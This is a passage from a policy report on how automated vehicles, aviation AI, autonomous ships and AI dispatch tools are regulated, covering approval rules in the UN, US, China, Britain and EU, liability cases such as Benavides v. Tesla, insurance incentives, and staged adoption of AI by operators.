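The authority can then run its own tests. Draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle rules, would let it test situations inside, at the edge of or outside the conditions the manufacturer has defined. If a car crashes during testing, the manufacturer must find the cause. If the driving system contributed, the manufacturer must show before approval that it has dealt with the problem.

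Once driverless cars are on the road, the manufacturer must keep monitoring them and reporting on their performance, and each car must carry a safety data recorder, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*. These requirements provide evidence that no company can collect before launch.

GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) records that the drafters chose to rely more on safety management, safety cases and monitoring than on pass-or-fail tests. This suits software that meets a huge variety of situations, but it leaves a lot to judgement. The rules don't specify whether a car should be 10% or 90% safer than the average driver, and one country's officials could accept a safety case that another's would reject. Governments are writing guidance to make such decisions more consistent, and could adopt it in March 2027,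 according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026).

#### Two versions for two treaties

The forum adopted the same technical requirements in two forms because countries belong to different treaties. UN Regulation 185 comes under a 1958 agreement whose members include the EU countries, Britain, Japan, South Korea and Australia. Members that apply the regulation accept each other's approvals, so a manufacturer approved in one can sell in the others. The Global Technical Regulation comes under a 1998 agreement whose members also include the United States, China, Canada and India. According to AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* (2026), each country decides how to write it into national law and can combine it with either self-certification or approval before sale.

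Neither UN rule has much legal force yet. UN News expected the rules to take effect in about a month, but the formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object to Regulation 185. It will take effect in late January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object, and any member can still opt out. Approval will allow a manufacturer to sell a car, but national traffic law will determine whether the car may carry passengers with nobody at the wheel.

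According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), members of the 1998 agreement are expected to start incorporating all or part of the Global Technical Regulation into their own rules, or to explain in writing why they can't. Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the text. American law requires vehicle standards to be specific and objective, but a safety case depends on whether an official finds its argument convincing.

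### What the United States requires

An American manufacturer certifies that its car meets federal standards for equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags. None of these standards covers how well software drives. A company whose driverless cars have ordinary controls, as Waymo's do, can therefore start a service without first showing NHTSA that they drive safely, although some states, including California, require a permit.

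A car without a steering wheel or pedals may need an exemption from federal safety standards, like the one Zoox received. Its maker usually has to show that the car is as safe overall as one that meets the standards. This requirement is currently the main way federal law makes a robotaxi company produce evidence before it can earn money.

NHTSA is now rewriting the standards so that such cars may no longer need exemptions. Together, the changes would also remove the occasion for NHTSA to ask a company like Zoox for evidence, although each change makes sense by itself. The proposal to drop the brake pedal would keep the same stopping distances, according to Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). NHTSA (2026) also proposed dropping the rules on clearing the windscreen for these cars, reasoning that the equipment exists to help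 a driver see.

The agency plans to replace it with something stronger. Its head, Jonathan Morrison, wants objective tests of how automated cars behave and hopes to finish the rules before President Trump's term ends in January 2029, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles* (Fischer, 2026) reported in September that NHTSA was still preparing the first request for public comment, which comes before a proposed rule. NHTSA is funding a three-year, $5 million project to gather data for the standards, according to its *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*. If that project runs its full length, it will end after Morrison's target date.

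If NHTSA finishes the equipment changes in 2027 and the driving tests in 2029, a company could spend two years launching cars without manual controls on less evidence than Zoox had to provide. During that time, NHTSA could still investigate defects and demand recalls. It would also receive crash reports, though it is renewing its reporting order with lighter requirements (NHTSA, 2026).

NHTSA had also proposed gathering evidence through a voluntary programme called AV STEP, in which companies would have reported data and undergone independent assessment in exchange for possible exemptions. It withdrew the proposal in June 2026 because few companies would have joined. Crowell & Moring quote a car industry group's warning that the burden of reporting would probably outweigh the benefits for most applicants. A company that can already launch without the programme gains little by joining. The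 National Safety Council, a non-profit group, had wanted the programme to be mandatory.

#### Bills in Congress

Congress has considered making safety cases compulsory, beginning with trucks. The BUILD America 250 Act, a large transport funding bill, passed a House committee by 62 votes to 2 in May 2026. *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026) reports that the bill would give the Transportation Department two years to write a standard for automated trucks. Manufacturers would then have to show in a safety case that a truck is at least as safe as one driven by a person. Time staff spend monitoring trucks remotely would count as driving time under the limits on working hours.

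Passenger cars have divided lawmakers more. The SELF DRIVE Act would set safety standards, override state laws on automated vehicles and allow cars without manual controls, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026). It advanced in February by 12 votes to 11, and one of its two sponsors, Debbie Dingell, withdrew her support and voted against it (Smart Cities Dive, 2026).

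By late September, the transport bill had stalled and Congress had extended existing funding to 11 December, according to KFBK News Radio's *EV Drivers Get Reprieve On Annual Fee* (2026). Meanwhile, states are writing their own rules for automated trucks amid public opposition and lawsuits (Chenoweth, *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules*, 2026).

### China and Britain

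In China, companies need government approval to sell cars with automated driving. In December 2025, the industry ministry conditionally approved two models at Level 3, where the car drives itself but a person must take over when asked. The cars could drive themselves only on certain roads, one at up to 50 km/h and the other at up to 80 km/h. By July 2026, a mandatory national standard for Levels 3 and 4 was going through approval (Huang, 2026, *US eyes looser robotaxi rules as China sets national standard*). China's representative told a UN working group that the standard builds on the draft Global Technical Regulation and adds more detailed provisions (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026, *ADS*).

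Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 also requires approval before use. The government must be satisfied that a vehicle can drive itself safely and legally, and the safety principles that guide its decisions must aim for at least the standard of a careful and competent human driver. A named company is responsible for how the vehicle drives. If nobody in the vehicle is ready to take over, a licensed operator must oversee the journey. The Act also makes it a crime for these companies to give false safety information or withhold information they must provide, which addresses the problem in the Cruise case. The government planned to offer permits for trial passenger services from spring 2026 and to have the full system working in the second half of 2027.

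| Rules for driverless cars | What the company must show before launch | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 185, not yet in force | Audited safety management, a safety case and test results | A national approval authority |
| US self-certification | That the car meets equipment standards | The company, with checks by NHTSA afterwards |
| US exemption | Usually that the car is as safe overall as one that complies | NHTSA |
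| China | That the car meets national requirements, with a detailed standard on the way | The industry ministry |
| Britain, planned for 2027 | That the car drives safely and legally, and that the company is fit to answer for it | The government |

### Aviation

Aircraft makers already need regulators' approval before they can use software in an aircraft. AI makes approval harder to get because engineers normally justify aircraft software by tracing each piece of code to a written requirement, but a neural network's behaviour comes from its training data.

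EASA published its first formal proposal on trustworthy AI in November 2025. It covers machine learning that assists people or acts under their oversight. Developers would have to define the conditions in which the system works, show that its training data represent those conditions, test it on new data and explain how people will understand and supervise it. EASA planned a second proposal to apply this framework to particular parts of aviation. It designed the framework to match the EU's general law on AI, so that companies wouldn't face conflicting demands.

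The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) is a plan rather than a set of rules. It distinguishes "learned" AI, which engineers train and then freeze, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in use. The FAA can test and approve a frozen version, but a system that keeps changing would need continual checks. The agency therefore proposes to move in small steps, gaining experience with lower-risk uses first.

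#### Flying with fewer pilots

Long flights carry three or four pilots so that some can rest while two fly. If one pilot flew alone during the cruise, the long middle part, while another slept, airlines could save money because a flight that now needs three pilots might need only two. Manufacturers hoped more automation, not necessarily machine learning, would make this possible. EASA began studying the idea after requests from industry.

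EASA would let one pilot fly while the other rested only if this was as safe as having two pilots at the controls. The study it commissioned concluded in 2025 that nobody could sufficiently demonstrate this with today's cockpits. A pilot flying alone has no colleague to catch mistakes, may become bored or tired, and could fall ill while the other is asleep. A pilot who has just woken up thinks slowly for some minutes, and may have to take over in an emergency during that time. When the pilot who is flying goes to the toilet, nobody is at the controls. EASA gave up its plan to change the rules soon and turned to research on more advanced cockpits.

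EASA required supporters of the change to show that it wouldn't cause more crashes. The study found that they couldn't show this, though it didn't find that the change would cause more crashes. As a result, airlines gave up a saving, but passengers gave up little or no safety, because the main benefit of the change was lower cost. A regulator that demanded the same certainty before allowing Waymo's present cars would delay a system that already prevents injuries.

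### Ships and trains

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, has planned its code for autonomous ships in two stages. Its timetable called for a voluntary code in 2026, then a mandatory one that governments would adopt by July 2030 and apply from January 2032. The IMO intends to use the years in between to learn from ships in service. The code sets goals instead of prescribing equipment. A human master must remain responsible for every ship and be able to intervene, but doesn't have to be aboard.

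Until 2032, the country whose flag a ship flies will decide how much its owner must show. Another country could require less than Japan required of the *Olympia Dream Seto*, and port inspectors can't detain a foreign ship merely for ignoring a voluntary code. The code's first version was also designed for cargo ships, leaving passenger ships for later.

European railways have a general method for assessing risk that dates from 2013, long before most current AI tools. A railway that plans a significant change must identify the hazards, show that it controls them and have an independent body check the work. The method covers changes to operations and organisation as well as to trains and tracks, so it can apply to an AI dispatcher.

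The railway itself judges whether a change is significant, based on how bad a failure could be, how new and complex the change is, and whether the railway could monitor and reverse it. These are good questions to ask about AI, but a company that wants to adopt AI quickly has a reason to understate how significant the change is.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence, sets its strictest duties for "high-risk" systems. Amendments in 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

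Most of the EU's AI Act doesn't apply directly to AI that serves as a safety component of cars, aircraft, trains or ships' equipment. Instead, the European Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules under the existing law for each kind of vehicle. Car makers will therefore face requirements on data quality or human oversight only once the Commission adds them to vehicle law.

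Outside the vehicle, the list of sensitive uses covers AI safety components for managing road traffic, but not air, rail or sea traffic. Crew-rostering software can also count as high-risk if it assigns work based on people's behaviour or personal traits. That provision is meant to protect workers from unfair treatment, so an airline could comply fully and still publish tiring rosters.

### What approval of the vehicle leaves out

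AUTOCRYPT notes that the UN rules cover the task of driving, which doesn't include choosing a destination or planning a route. Software that sends 200 robotaxis to a stadium at once could block the street for ambulances even if every car drove perfectly.

The UN working group also left remote assistance for later, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Yet one of Waymo's school bus violations followed a wrong answer from a remote assistant. In December 2025, a power cut put out many of San Francisco's traffic lights, and Waymo's cars sent so many requests for confirmation that its staff couldn't answer them quickly. Cars stopped in the road and added to the congestion. A test of one car at one dark traffic light would probably not have revealed this problem. In October 2026, the European Commission suggested requiring an emergency recovery plan for fleet-wide failures (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

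Airlines have a similar gap in oversight between the approved aircraft and the tools used around it. The law limits pilots' duty hours and requires minimum rest, whether a person or an AI agent writes the roster. But an airline doesn't usually have to show how its software chooses among the lawful rosters. If the software saves money by moving hundreds of rosters close to the legal maximum, the pilots as a group would be more tired than before, even though each roster is lawful.

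In aircraft maintenance, the regulator approves a programme that sets maximum intervals between inspections. If AI recommends extending an interval, the airline normally needs approval. The airline may not need approval if AI only reschedules work within the intervals, even if that moves the inspection of a worn part from the first permitted week to the last.

These tools still receive some oversight. An airline's safety management system should assess any change that could create a hazard, and the regulator can inspect how well it does so. But the airline judges its own evidence, often after seeing how much money the tool could save. EASA's draft qualification requirements would narrow this gap in oversight. A regulator could concentrate on tools whose output nobody fully checks and leave the rest to the operator.

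### Do common rules remove the advantage of cutting corners?

In the earlier example of two airlines, a rule requiring both to test for a year would leave each $4 million better off. The rule works only if breaking it costs an airline more than the $6 million it would gain by adopting immediately. A $30 million fine would deter an airline only if it expected a more than one-in-five chance of getting caught. Requiring approval before use is easier to enforce, because an airline without approval can't openly start using the system.

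A common rule can also lead companies to cut corners elsewhere. From December 2017, most American truckers had to record their driving hours electronically instead of on paper, which made it much harder to cheat on the limits. The recorders did not use AI. Scott, Balthrop and Miller (2021), in *Unintended responses to IT-enabled monitoring*, found better compliance with the limits but no fall in accidents. Drivers at small companies were caught speeding more often, probably because they were trying to complete the same deliveries in fewer hours. Strict approval requirements for AI in vehicles could similarly lead operators to look for savings in dispatch or remote assistance, where regulators require less proof of safety.

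Under Regulation 185, a manufacturer can seek approval in one country and sell in many, so it has an incentive to choose the least demanding authority. At a UN meeting in January 2026, Switzerland asked whether the required competencies would apply to authorities that only receive another country's approval. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Britain's representative answered that they would apply only to authorities that grant approval. Countries that lack experts can therefore rely on those that have them, but every country that accepts an approval depends on the granting authority to do its job.

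Volkswagen sold diesel cars in Europe with software that detected emissions tests and cheated on them. The software used fixed rules rather than machine learning. European authorities had approved the cars, but American regulators exposed the cheating in 2015. The EU then gave the Commission power to test cars already on sale and order recalls. For automated cars, such checks would have to include the reports that manufacturers file after launch. FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), a statement from the international federation of motoring clubs, likewise calls for close monitoring of real-world results and describes the new rules as a beginning rather than "the definitive validation of this technology".

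Common rules remove the advantage of a shortcut only where they cover that shortcut and somebody enforces them equally. Rules that fall short of this can still be worth having, because a careful company loses less by testing if most of its rivals have to test too.

### Do strict rules send companies elsewhere?

Uber's move from California to Arizona shows that a company can leave to avoid a permit. But Uber was moving test cars, which can collect data almost anywhere. A company that wants paying passengers has to operate where they live. Waymo has built a large service in California even though the state requires permits and has used them to restrict the company.

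Unclear rules may drive away more investment than strict ones. General Motors stopped work in 2024 on the Origin, a vehicle without ordinary controls, partly because it didn't know whether regulators would allow the design, according to Transport Topics (2026). GM abandoned the vehicle instead of taking it to another country. A recent scandal at its robotaxi company, after one of the company's cars dragged a pedestrian, also contributed to the decision.

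American officials often speak as though countries were in the same race as companies. The Transportation Department has described its policy as part of "a race with China to out-innovate", according to Sidley. *Fong Autonomous Trucking Framework Provisions Pass Committee* (2026), from the Office of Congressman Vince Fong, argues for the truck rules by citing other nations' rapid adoption. But China's example is a better argument for deciding quickly than for having few rules, since China requires approval before sale and is preparing a mandatory standard. Companies can plan more easily around a demanding rule that takes six months to apply than around a lenient one that may take three years to appear.

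A country also has more reason than a company to be careful. If it allows dangerous robotaxis, its own citizens get hurt, and they can vote against the government. Shipping lacks this protection because a country can earn fees from ships that rarely visit it and have foreign crews. Countries are therefore more likely to compete by lowering standards for autonomous ships than for driverless cars.

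Trade could weaken the protection for cars. Fischer reports that the US strategy of September 2026 includes seeking recognition abroad for American self-certification. If other countries accepted it for automated driving, an American manufacturer could sell cars there without first showing officials a safety case, and people in those countries would bear the risk of relying on the manufacturer's own judgment that its cars were safe. Those countries could limit the risk by keeping the power to take unsafe cars off their roads, as port authorities do with ships, but they would first have to find out that the cars were unsafe.

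## Can liability and insurance do what regulators do not?

A regulator may never examine the software that writes an airline's rosters, but if exhausted pilots crash, a court can make the airline pay. Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm done to others, applies to every tool an operator uses, including those that nobody had to approve. Managers who expect to pay for accidents have a reason to prevent them.

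Under strict liability, a company pays for harm it causes even if it was careful, while under negligence it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. American courts often judge whether care was reasonable by comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. Suppose a second check of AI-planned routes in storms costs an airline $50,000 a year and removes a yearly one-in-1,000 chance of a $200 million crash. The check prevents $200,000 of expected harm a year, so a court could find the airline negligent for leaving it out.

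The airline could not defend itself simply by showing that its rivals left out the check too. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1932 American ruling about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Most tugs had none, but the court still found a breach of duty because a radio cost little compared with the cargo lost. Liability can therefore, in principle, restrain a whole industry that is omitting the same precaution, but its effect in practice depends on how much of the harm companies pay for.

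### Benavides v. Tesla

The best-known recent case involves a car maker and a private driver, not a transport operator. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida. Autopilot is a driver-assistance system that relies partly on machine learning and requires the driver to keep watching the road. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit an SUV parked on the shoulder, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. The crash killed her and severely injured him.

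The victims' lawyers argued that Tesla should have prevented drivers from using Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for, used a camera to check that they were paying attention, and made the car brake for hazards outside its lane. Tesla (2025) replied that no car could have prevented the crash in 2019, and that McGee had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control. Michigan Public's *A jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million* (2025) reports that McGee admitted being distracted but testified, "I trusted the technology too much."

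In August 2025, the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It put the victims' losses at $129 million, making Tesla's share $42.6 million. It also awarded $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. McGee had already settled with the victims and was not a defendant, so he will not pay the other 67%, according to The Express Tribune's *Florida jury orders Tesla to pay $243m in 2019 autopilot crash* (2025).

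The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business lobby that supports Tesla, lists the appeal as pending. The two sides also disagree about a limit on punitive damages, and if Tesla's reading is right, it owes at most $172 million. Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, has asked the appeals court to overturn the verdict or reduce the award, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

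The punitive damages matter because most crashes never lead to a verdict. The full award is about 5.7 times Tesla's share of the victims' losses, so a company that paid such an award after one in 5.7 similar crashes, and nothing after the others, would on average pay its share of the harm. Settlements in the other crashes would raise that average. Without punitive damages, a 33% share might not deter a company even if it lost every case. In the earlier worked example, the operator would pay $0.66 million for each $2 million incident, just under the $0.68 million at which testing first became worthwhile.

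The Chamber's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues that such awards will deter companies from adding safety features. For example, a car that brakes for objects outside its lane may also brake for harmless ones and be hit from behind. More broadly, a company pays for the people its system injures but earns nothing from those it saves. Florida's courts can allow for this by weighing a design's risks against its benefits. The Chamber's objection is also weaker against limiting Autopilot to suitable roads, because drivers would have kept its benefits there.

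Research on this question is inconclusive. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) cites studies in which greater liability sometimes encouraged innovation and sometimes discouraged it, and others in which it did little to improve product safety.

### Where liability fails

The Benavides case nearly lacked some of its most important evidence. Tesla said for more than a year that it had never received the complete crash data from McGee's car. The victims' experts then recovered the data from the car's computer and found that the car had sent it to Tesla after the crash, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025). Tesla called this an honest mistake and says the judge rejected the claim that it had acted in bad faith. Either way, victims who couldn't afford such experts would have gone to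 trial without the data.

Some harm cannot be traced to its cause even with perfect records. Suppose an AI rostering tool makes pilots more tired and raises the number of incidents across the industry from 20 to 23 a year. The chance that the tool caused any given incident is then about 13%. A civil court usually requires a victim to show that the tool more likely than not caused the harm. If nothing else distinguishes the incidents, no victim can show this, and the airlines pay for none of the harm the tool caused.

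A company also can't pay more than it owns. A ferry company worth $30 million might have a 2% yearly chance of an accident that would do $100 million of harm. The expected harm would be $2 million a year, but the company's own expected loss would be only $0.6 million. A safety check costing $0.5 million a year that halved the risk would prevent $1 million of expected harm but save the company only $0.3 million, so a manager who looked only at the money would reject it. Trout cites strong evidence of this effect from studies of environmental damage. Large shipping companies can face a similar limit, because international conventions let shipowners cap their liability for many claims according to the size of the ship.

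The risk of bankruptcy can make a company more or less careful, depending on what might cause it. Trout describes a model in which companies that mainly fear being bankrupted by an accident may take more care than usual, while companies that mainly fear running out of money for ordinary business reasons, such as start-ups short of funding, may take less.

Contracts can move the cost of an accident away from the company best able to prevent it. The supplier of an AI routing tool may require an airline to have its staff check every recommendation and to accept responsibility for the result. This is reasonable if the staff have the time and information to check. But the same terms also protect a supplier that knows its customers' dispatchers approve routes in seconds. A large airline may be able to negotiate better terms, but a small one may have to accept the contract or do without the tool.

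Finally, a court may order payment long after a company has profited from moving quickly. The Benavides verdict came more than six years after the crash. Suppose an operator gains $10 million by launching early and expects to pay $15 million in damages seven years later. If it discounts future payments at 10% a year, those damages are equivalent to only $7.7 million today, so the early launch looks profitable. Settlements are often faster, but other companies learn less from them. In September 2026, Tesla settled another fatal Autopilot case on undisclosed terms before it reached a jury, according to Electrek.

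### The EU's new rules for software

EU countries must bring their laws into line with the Product Liability Directive, *Directive 2024/2853* (2024), by 9 December 2026. The directive makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by defective products even if they were careful. The law firm Wolf Theiss notes that it covers all software for the first time, whether sold separately or built into a product. The new rules apply to products that reach the market after the December deadline, so the old rules will still cover many tools already in use.

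The directive makes it easier to prove that a defective product caused harm. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and can sometimes presume that a product was defective or that the defect caused the harm, according to Linklaters' *The Product Liability Directive*. This could help a passenger who cannot examine a neural network. The directive also prevents companies from using a contract to exclude or limit their liability to injured people, as the law firm Reed Smith points out.

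The directive also treats shared blame differently from Florida law. Another party's fault does not reduce what a manufacturer owes a victim, though the manufacturer may be able to recover part of the money from that party. If a European court found the same defect in a case like Benavides, the car maker could owe the victims all of their compensation instead of a third. The total might still be much smaller, because European courts usually award less and the directive doesn't provide for punitive damages.

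The directive still doesn't require companies to have enough money or insurance to pay, and it does little to make them pay sooner. Victims have three years to sue after they learn of the harm, the defect and who is responsible. Their rights normally expire ten years after the product goes on sale, or up to 25 years after if an injury appears late, according to Cuatrecasas' *New directive on liability for defective products*.

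A wrong recommendation also does not prove that a tool is defective. The test is whether the tool was as safe as people were entitled to expect, and judges have little experience of applying it to a tool that everyone knows will sometimes be wrong. Faegre Drinker (2026) reported in June that many countries had made little progress towards adopting the rules, and that significant national differences were already appearing.

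### Who pays when an operator follows bad advice?

Suppose an airline's dispatcher accepts an AI-planned route that takes an international flight into a hailstorm, and passengers are hurt. Under the Montreal Convention, a treaty that covers most international flights, the airline must compensate each injured passenger for proven losses up to roughly $200,000, even if it did nothing wrong. It must also pay for losses above that amount unless it proves that it wasn't negligent or that someone else was entirely to blame. The airline would struggle to prove that the AI's supplier was entirely to blame if its own dispatcher could have rejected the route.

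In the EU, the passengers might also have a claim against the supplier if they could show that the software was defective. National law and treaties still mostly govern claims against an operator for carelessness or breach of contract. The EU planned separate rules for fault-based claims involving AI but abandoned them in 2025, as Kierans and colleagues note.

An airline that has paid for an accident caused by faulty software can try to recover the money from the supplier, but how much it gets depends largely on their contract. If the accident costs $50 million and the contract limits the supplier's liability to $1 million, the supplier bears 2% of the cost, although it knows far more than the airline about why the software failed. A robotaxi company that writes its own software has no supplier to share the cost, so it has more reason to fix faults.

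Liability may even lead dispatchers to rely less on their own judgment. If a dispatcher rejects the AI's route and the flight goes wrong, the records will show that the airline ignored a warning, whereas an airline whose dispatcher accepted a bad route can at least say that it followed an approved tool. An airline worried about lawsuits might therefore discourage its staff from overruling the AI, even when they have good reasons.

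### How insurance can reward caution

Insurance could change the ferry company's decision. Leaving aside the insurer's own costs, full cover would cost the company $2 million a year without the safety check and $1 million with it. The company would save $1 million by spending $0.5 million, so it would carry out the check. It would also see the saving in its next premium, long before any court case.

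But the company wouldn't buy this insurance voluntarily. Going without costs it only $0.6 million a year in expected losses, because its creditors and victims would bear the rest. The government would have to make the insurance compulsory. Trout cites a study of drilling companies as evidence that such a requirement can reduce harm.

The insurer must also be able to see whether the company carries out the check. If it can't, careful and careless companies pay the same premium, and full insurance gives both less reason to prevent accidents, an effect economists call moral hazard. Insurers limit it by leaving part of each loss with the customer, inspecting the business, requiring precautions and refusing some claims. For example, an insurer could offer an airline a lower premium if regular tests showed that its dispatchers caught most of the bad advice planted among the AI's recommendations.

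### The mixed record of insurers

Insurance makes an industry safer only if insurers' efforts to prevent accidents outweigh moral hazard. Trout expects this to be most likely for rare disasters that hurt people who aren't the company's customers, since customers can leave over poor safety. In transport, an oil spill from a ship fits this description better than an injury to an airline passenger, although passengers can't respond to safety lapses they don't know about.

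Insurers have sometimes done a regulator's work well. They have enforced safety codes, audited companies and paid for research, including the crash studies of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). But they have also underpriced coverage to win customers, and some have encouraged companies to meet requirements only on paper or to hide information to avoid liability. Trout considers the kind of cooperation that produced the IIHS an exception. Trout works for a company that insures AI, and the paper is mainly about AI developers and draws mostly on theory. It is therefore more useful for identifying where insurance could help than for estimating how much it would help an airline.

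Insurers may also charge more for AI or refuse to cover it, because they lack past claims and because one faulty update could affect many customers at once. Suppose an insurer covers 50 airlines, each with a 1% yearly chance of a $100 million loss. It expects to pay $50 million a year on average. If the losses are independent, its yearly payout will exceed $300 million less than once in 500 years. If all 50 airlines use the same tool and it fails everywhere at once, the average is the same, but the insurer faces a $5 billion loss once a century.

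In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policies for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that let insurers exclude generative AI from general business liability cover. An operator that loses this cover may stop using a dangerous tool, but it may also give up a safe one or use either without insurance. Raising premiums for everyone who uses AI has a similar fault, because it gives careful operators no advantage over careless ones.

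### Airlines, ships and robotaxis

Airlines in the EU and the United States must carry liability insurance, and their policies commonly require them to obey safety orders from aviation authorities. This gives airlines another reason to follow the rules, but adds little where there are no rules, as with much route-planning software.

Aviation insurers went further in the late 1990s, when they excluded losses from computers misreading the year 2000, then restored much of the cover for airlines that could show they had prepared. That problem involved ordinary software, and everyone knew what the fault was and when to expect it. An insurer would find it harder to write questions that expose an unknown weakness in an AI tool.

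Trout recommends a specialised insurer for AI developers, preferably one owned by its customers. Shipowners have an arrangement closer to this. Twelve mutual insurers, known as P&I clubs, cover the liabilities of about 90% of the world's ocean-going tonnage. Shipowners own the clubs, and the clubs share the largest claims, so one careless owner costs the others money. The clubs can inspect ships and restrict cover until the owner makes repairs. They have also agreed to limit the discounts they offer to attract each other's members, which makes it harder for an owner to avoid a club's demands by switching to another.

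But the clubs also require ships to be approved by classification societies, so those societies' difficulty in judging navigation software affects the clubs too. The clubs may be able to learn from claims instead. NorthStandard, one of the 12 clubs, took part in the study of Orca AI's navigation system and could compare accidents on ships with and without such systems.

California requires a company testing or running driverless cars to have $5 million in insurance or an equivalent guarantee, about 2% of the Benavides award. The low minimum matters little for Waymo, whose owner could pay far more, but a start-up could cause much more harm than it could pay for. Insurers may still learn things about robotaxis that the public doesn't know. An insurer could refuse to cover Waymo's rivals until they disclosed their driverless mileage, though the figures might stay confidential.

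Under a 2018 British law, when a car injures someone while driving itself, its insurer must compensate the victim, who doesn't have to wait while companies argue about whose software failed. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was responsible.

### What still needs a regulator

Liability and insurance can replace some detailed rules where accidents are frequent, easy to trace and cheap enough for the operator to pay for. For example, a regulator doesn't need to tell a robotaxi company how to avoid scraping parked cars, because the company will soon have to pay for the damage and so has a reason to prevent it.

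Liability and insurance can't replace approval or inspection where one failure could kill hundreds of people. An airline may go decades without a crash, so its insurer has almost no evidence for judging a new tool. A court can't restore the lives lost, and even a very large award may come too late to influence the managers who chose the tool. An insurer can stop an operator by withdrawing cover that the law requires, but it would need evidence of danger and might lose a valuable customer.

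Regulators can strengthen both liability and insurance. They can require operators to carry enough insurance for a serious accident and to record what the AI recommended, what the person decided and how long the decision took. With those records, a court could find out whether anyone had really checked a recommendation that led to a death, and an insurer could charge operators more for inadequate checking before an accident happened.

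## How can an operator adopt AI without losing control of safety?

An airline can find out for itself whether its dispatchers check the AI's advice, without waiting for a court or an insurer to do so. It can introduce the tool in stages, collect evidence at each stage and keep the ability to go back. Stopping is often the hard part, because managers have already paid for the tool and announced it by the time bad results arrive.

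### From proposal to full use

Alaska Airlines introduced its route-planning tool, Flyways, in steps. It announced a multi-year contract after two years of work with the supplier and a six-month trial (Alaska Airlines, 2021). The software found a way to save distance and fuel on 64% of mainline flights, and dispatchers accepted 32% of its recommendations, so it changed the route of about one flight in five. The trial covered only a small fraction of the airline's schedule (Kahn, 2021, *Alaska Airlines pioneers A.I. to plan flight routes, saving fuel and time*).

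Dispatchers had good reasons to refuse routes that Flyways suggested. It might send a flight towards a storm because it predicted that the storm would clear in time, and a dispatcher might not want to rely on that prediction. An airline can learn a lot from such refusals by checking the next day whether the storm did clear. Alaska reported its results as fuel, emissions and minutes saved, which don't show how many of the suggested routes would have been dangerous.

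The table shows how an airline could organise the stages for a tool like this. The safety officer runs the airline's safety management system.

| Stage | Evidence required | Who decides to go on | Who can stop it | What triggers withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard assessment | List of hazards, limits on use, supplier's test data | Head of operations | Safety officer | A serious hazard that nobody can control |
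| Shadow operation | Comparison with dispatchers' own routes, including old storm days | Head of operations | Safety officer | More dangerous routes than the agreed limit |
| Limited use | Share of planted errors caught, workload, near misses | Chief executive | Safety officer, or the chief dispatcher on shift | Too few planted errors caught, or a serious incident |
| Wider use | Complete results of the limited trial, and enough staff who can plan unaided | Chief executive, with the board's agreement | The same people, the board or the regulator | The same triggers, checked every few months |
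| Each software update | Results on stored cases, and the supplier's account of the change | Safety officer | Chief dispatcher on shift | A new dangerous route in a stored case |

EASA's suggested questions for the hazard assessment include what the system should not be used for, whether the tests cover abnormal conditions, and whether the job left to people is realistic when things go wrong. The airline might, for example, rule out using a dispatch tool for flights near volcanic ash. It should also ask what data the tool lacks, since the app that sent pilots to Hanover failed because it had no data on traffic.

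During shadow operation, experienced colleagues can compare the software's route for each flight with the dispatcher's without knowing which is which. Shadow operation can reveal faults that earlier tests miss. In experiments with upgrades to AI that controls robots, *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) found that tests in an isolated copy of the system caught 60% of the faults detected before launch, and shadow operation caught the other 40%. Some faults appeared only under live timing. The proportions would differ for a dispatch tool, but it could also have faults that appear only in live use, because weather feeds sometimes arrive late or incomplete.

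Limited use is the first stage at which the advice can affect a flight, so the airline might begin with a few experienced dispatchers and routes with several alternative airports. It should measure the dispatchers' workload as well as their decisions. Before Flyways, dispatchers usually settled a route once, about two hours before take-off, but Kahn reports that the software can suggest several changes during those two hours. Each suggestion takes time to check. *VeriWeave Govern* (2026), which is about AI agents in offices, warns that people who must review too many low-risk cases may approve them mechanically or bypass the check. An airline could avoid this by hiding suggestions that would save only a few gallons of fuel.

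The airline should practise switching the tool off before using it more widely. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a guide to software that learns by trial and error, likewise recommends full use only after engineers have tested the monitoring and the process for returning to the previous system.

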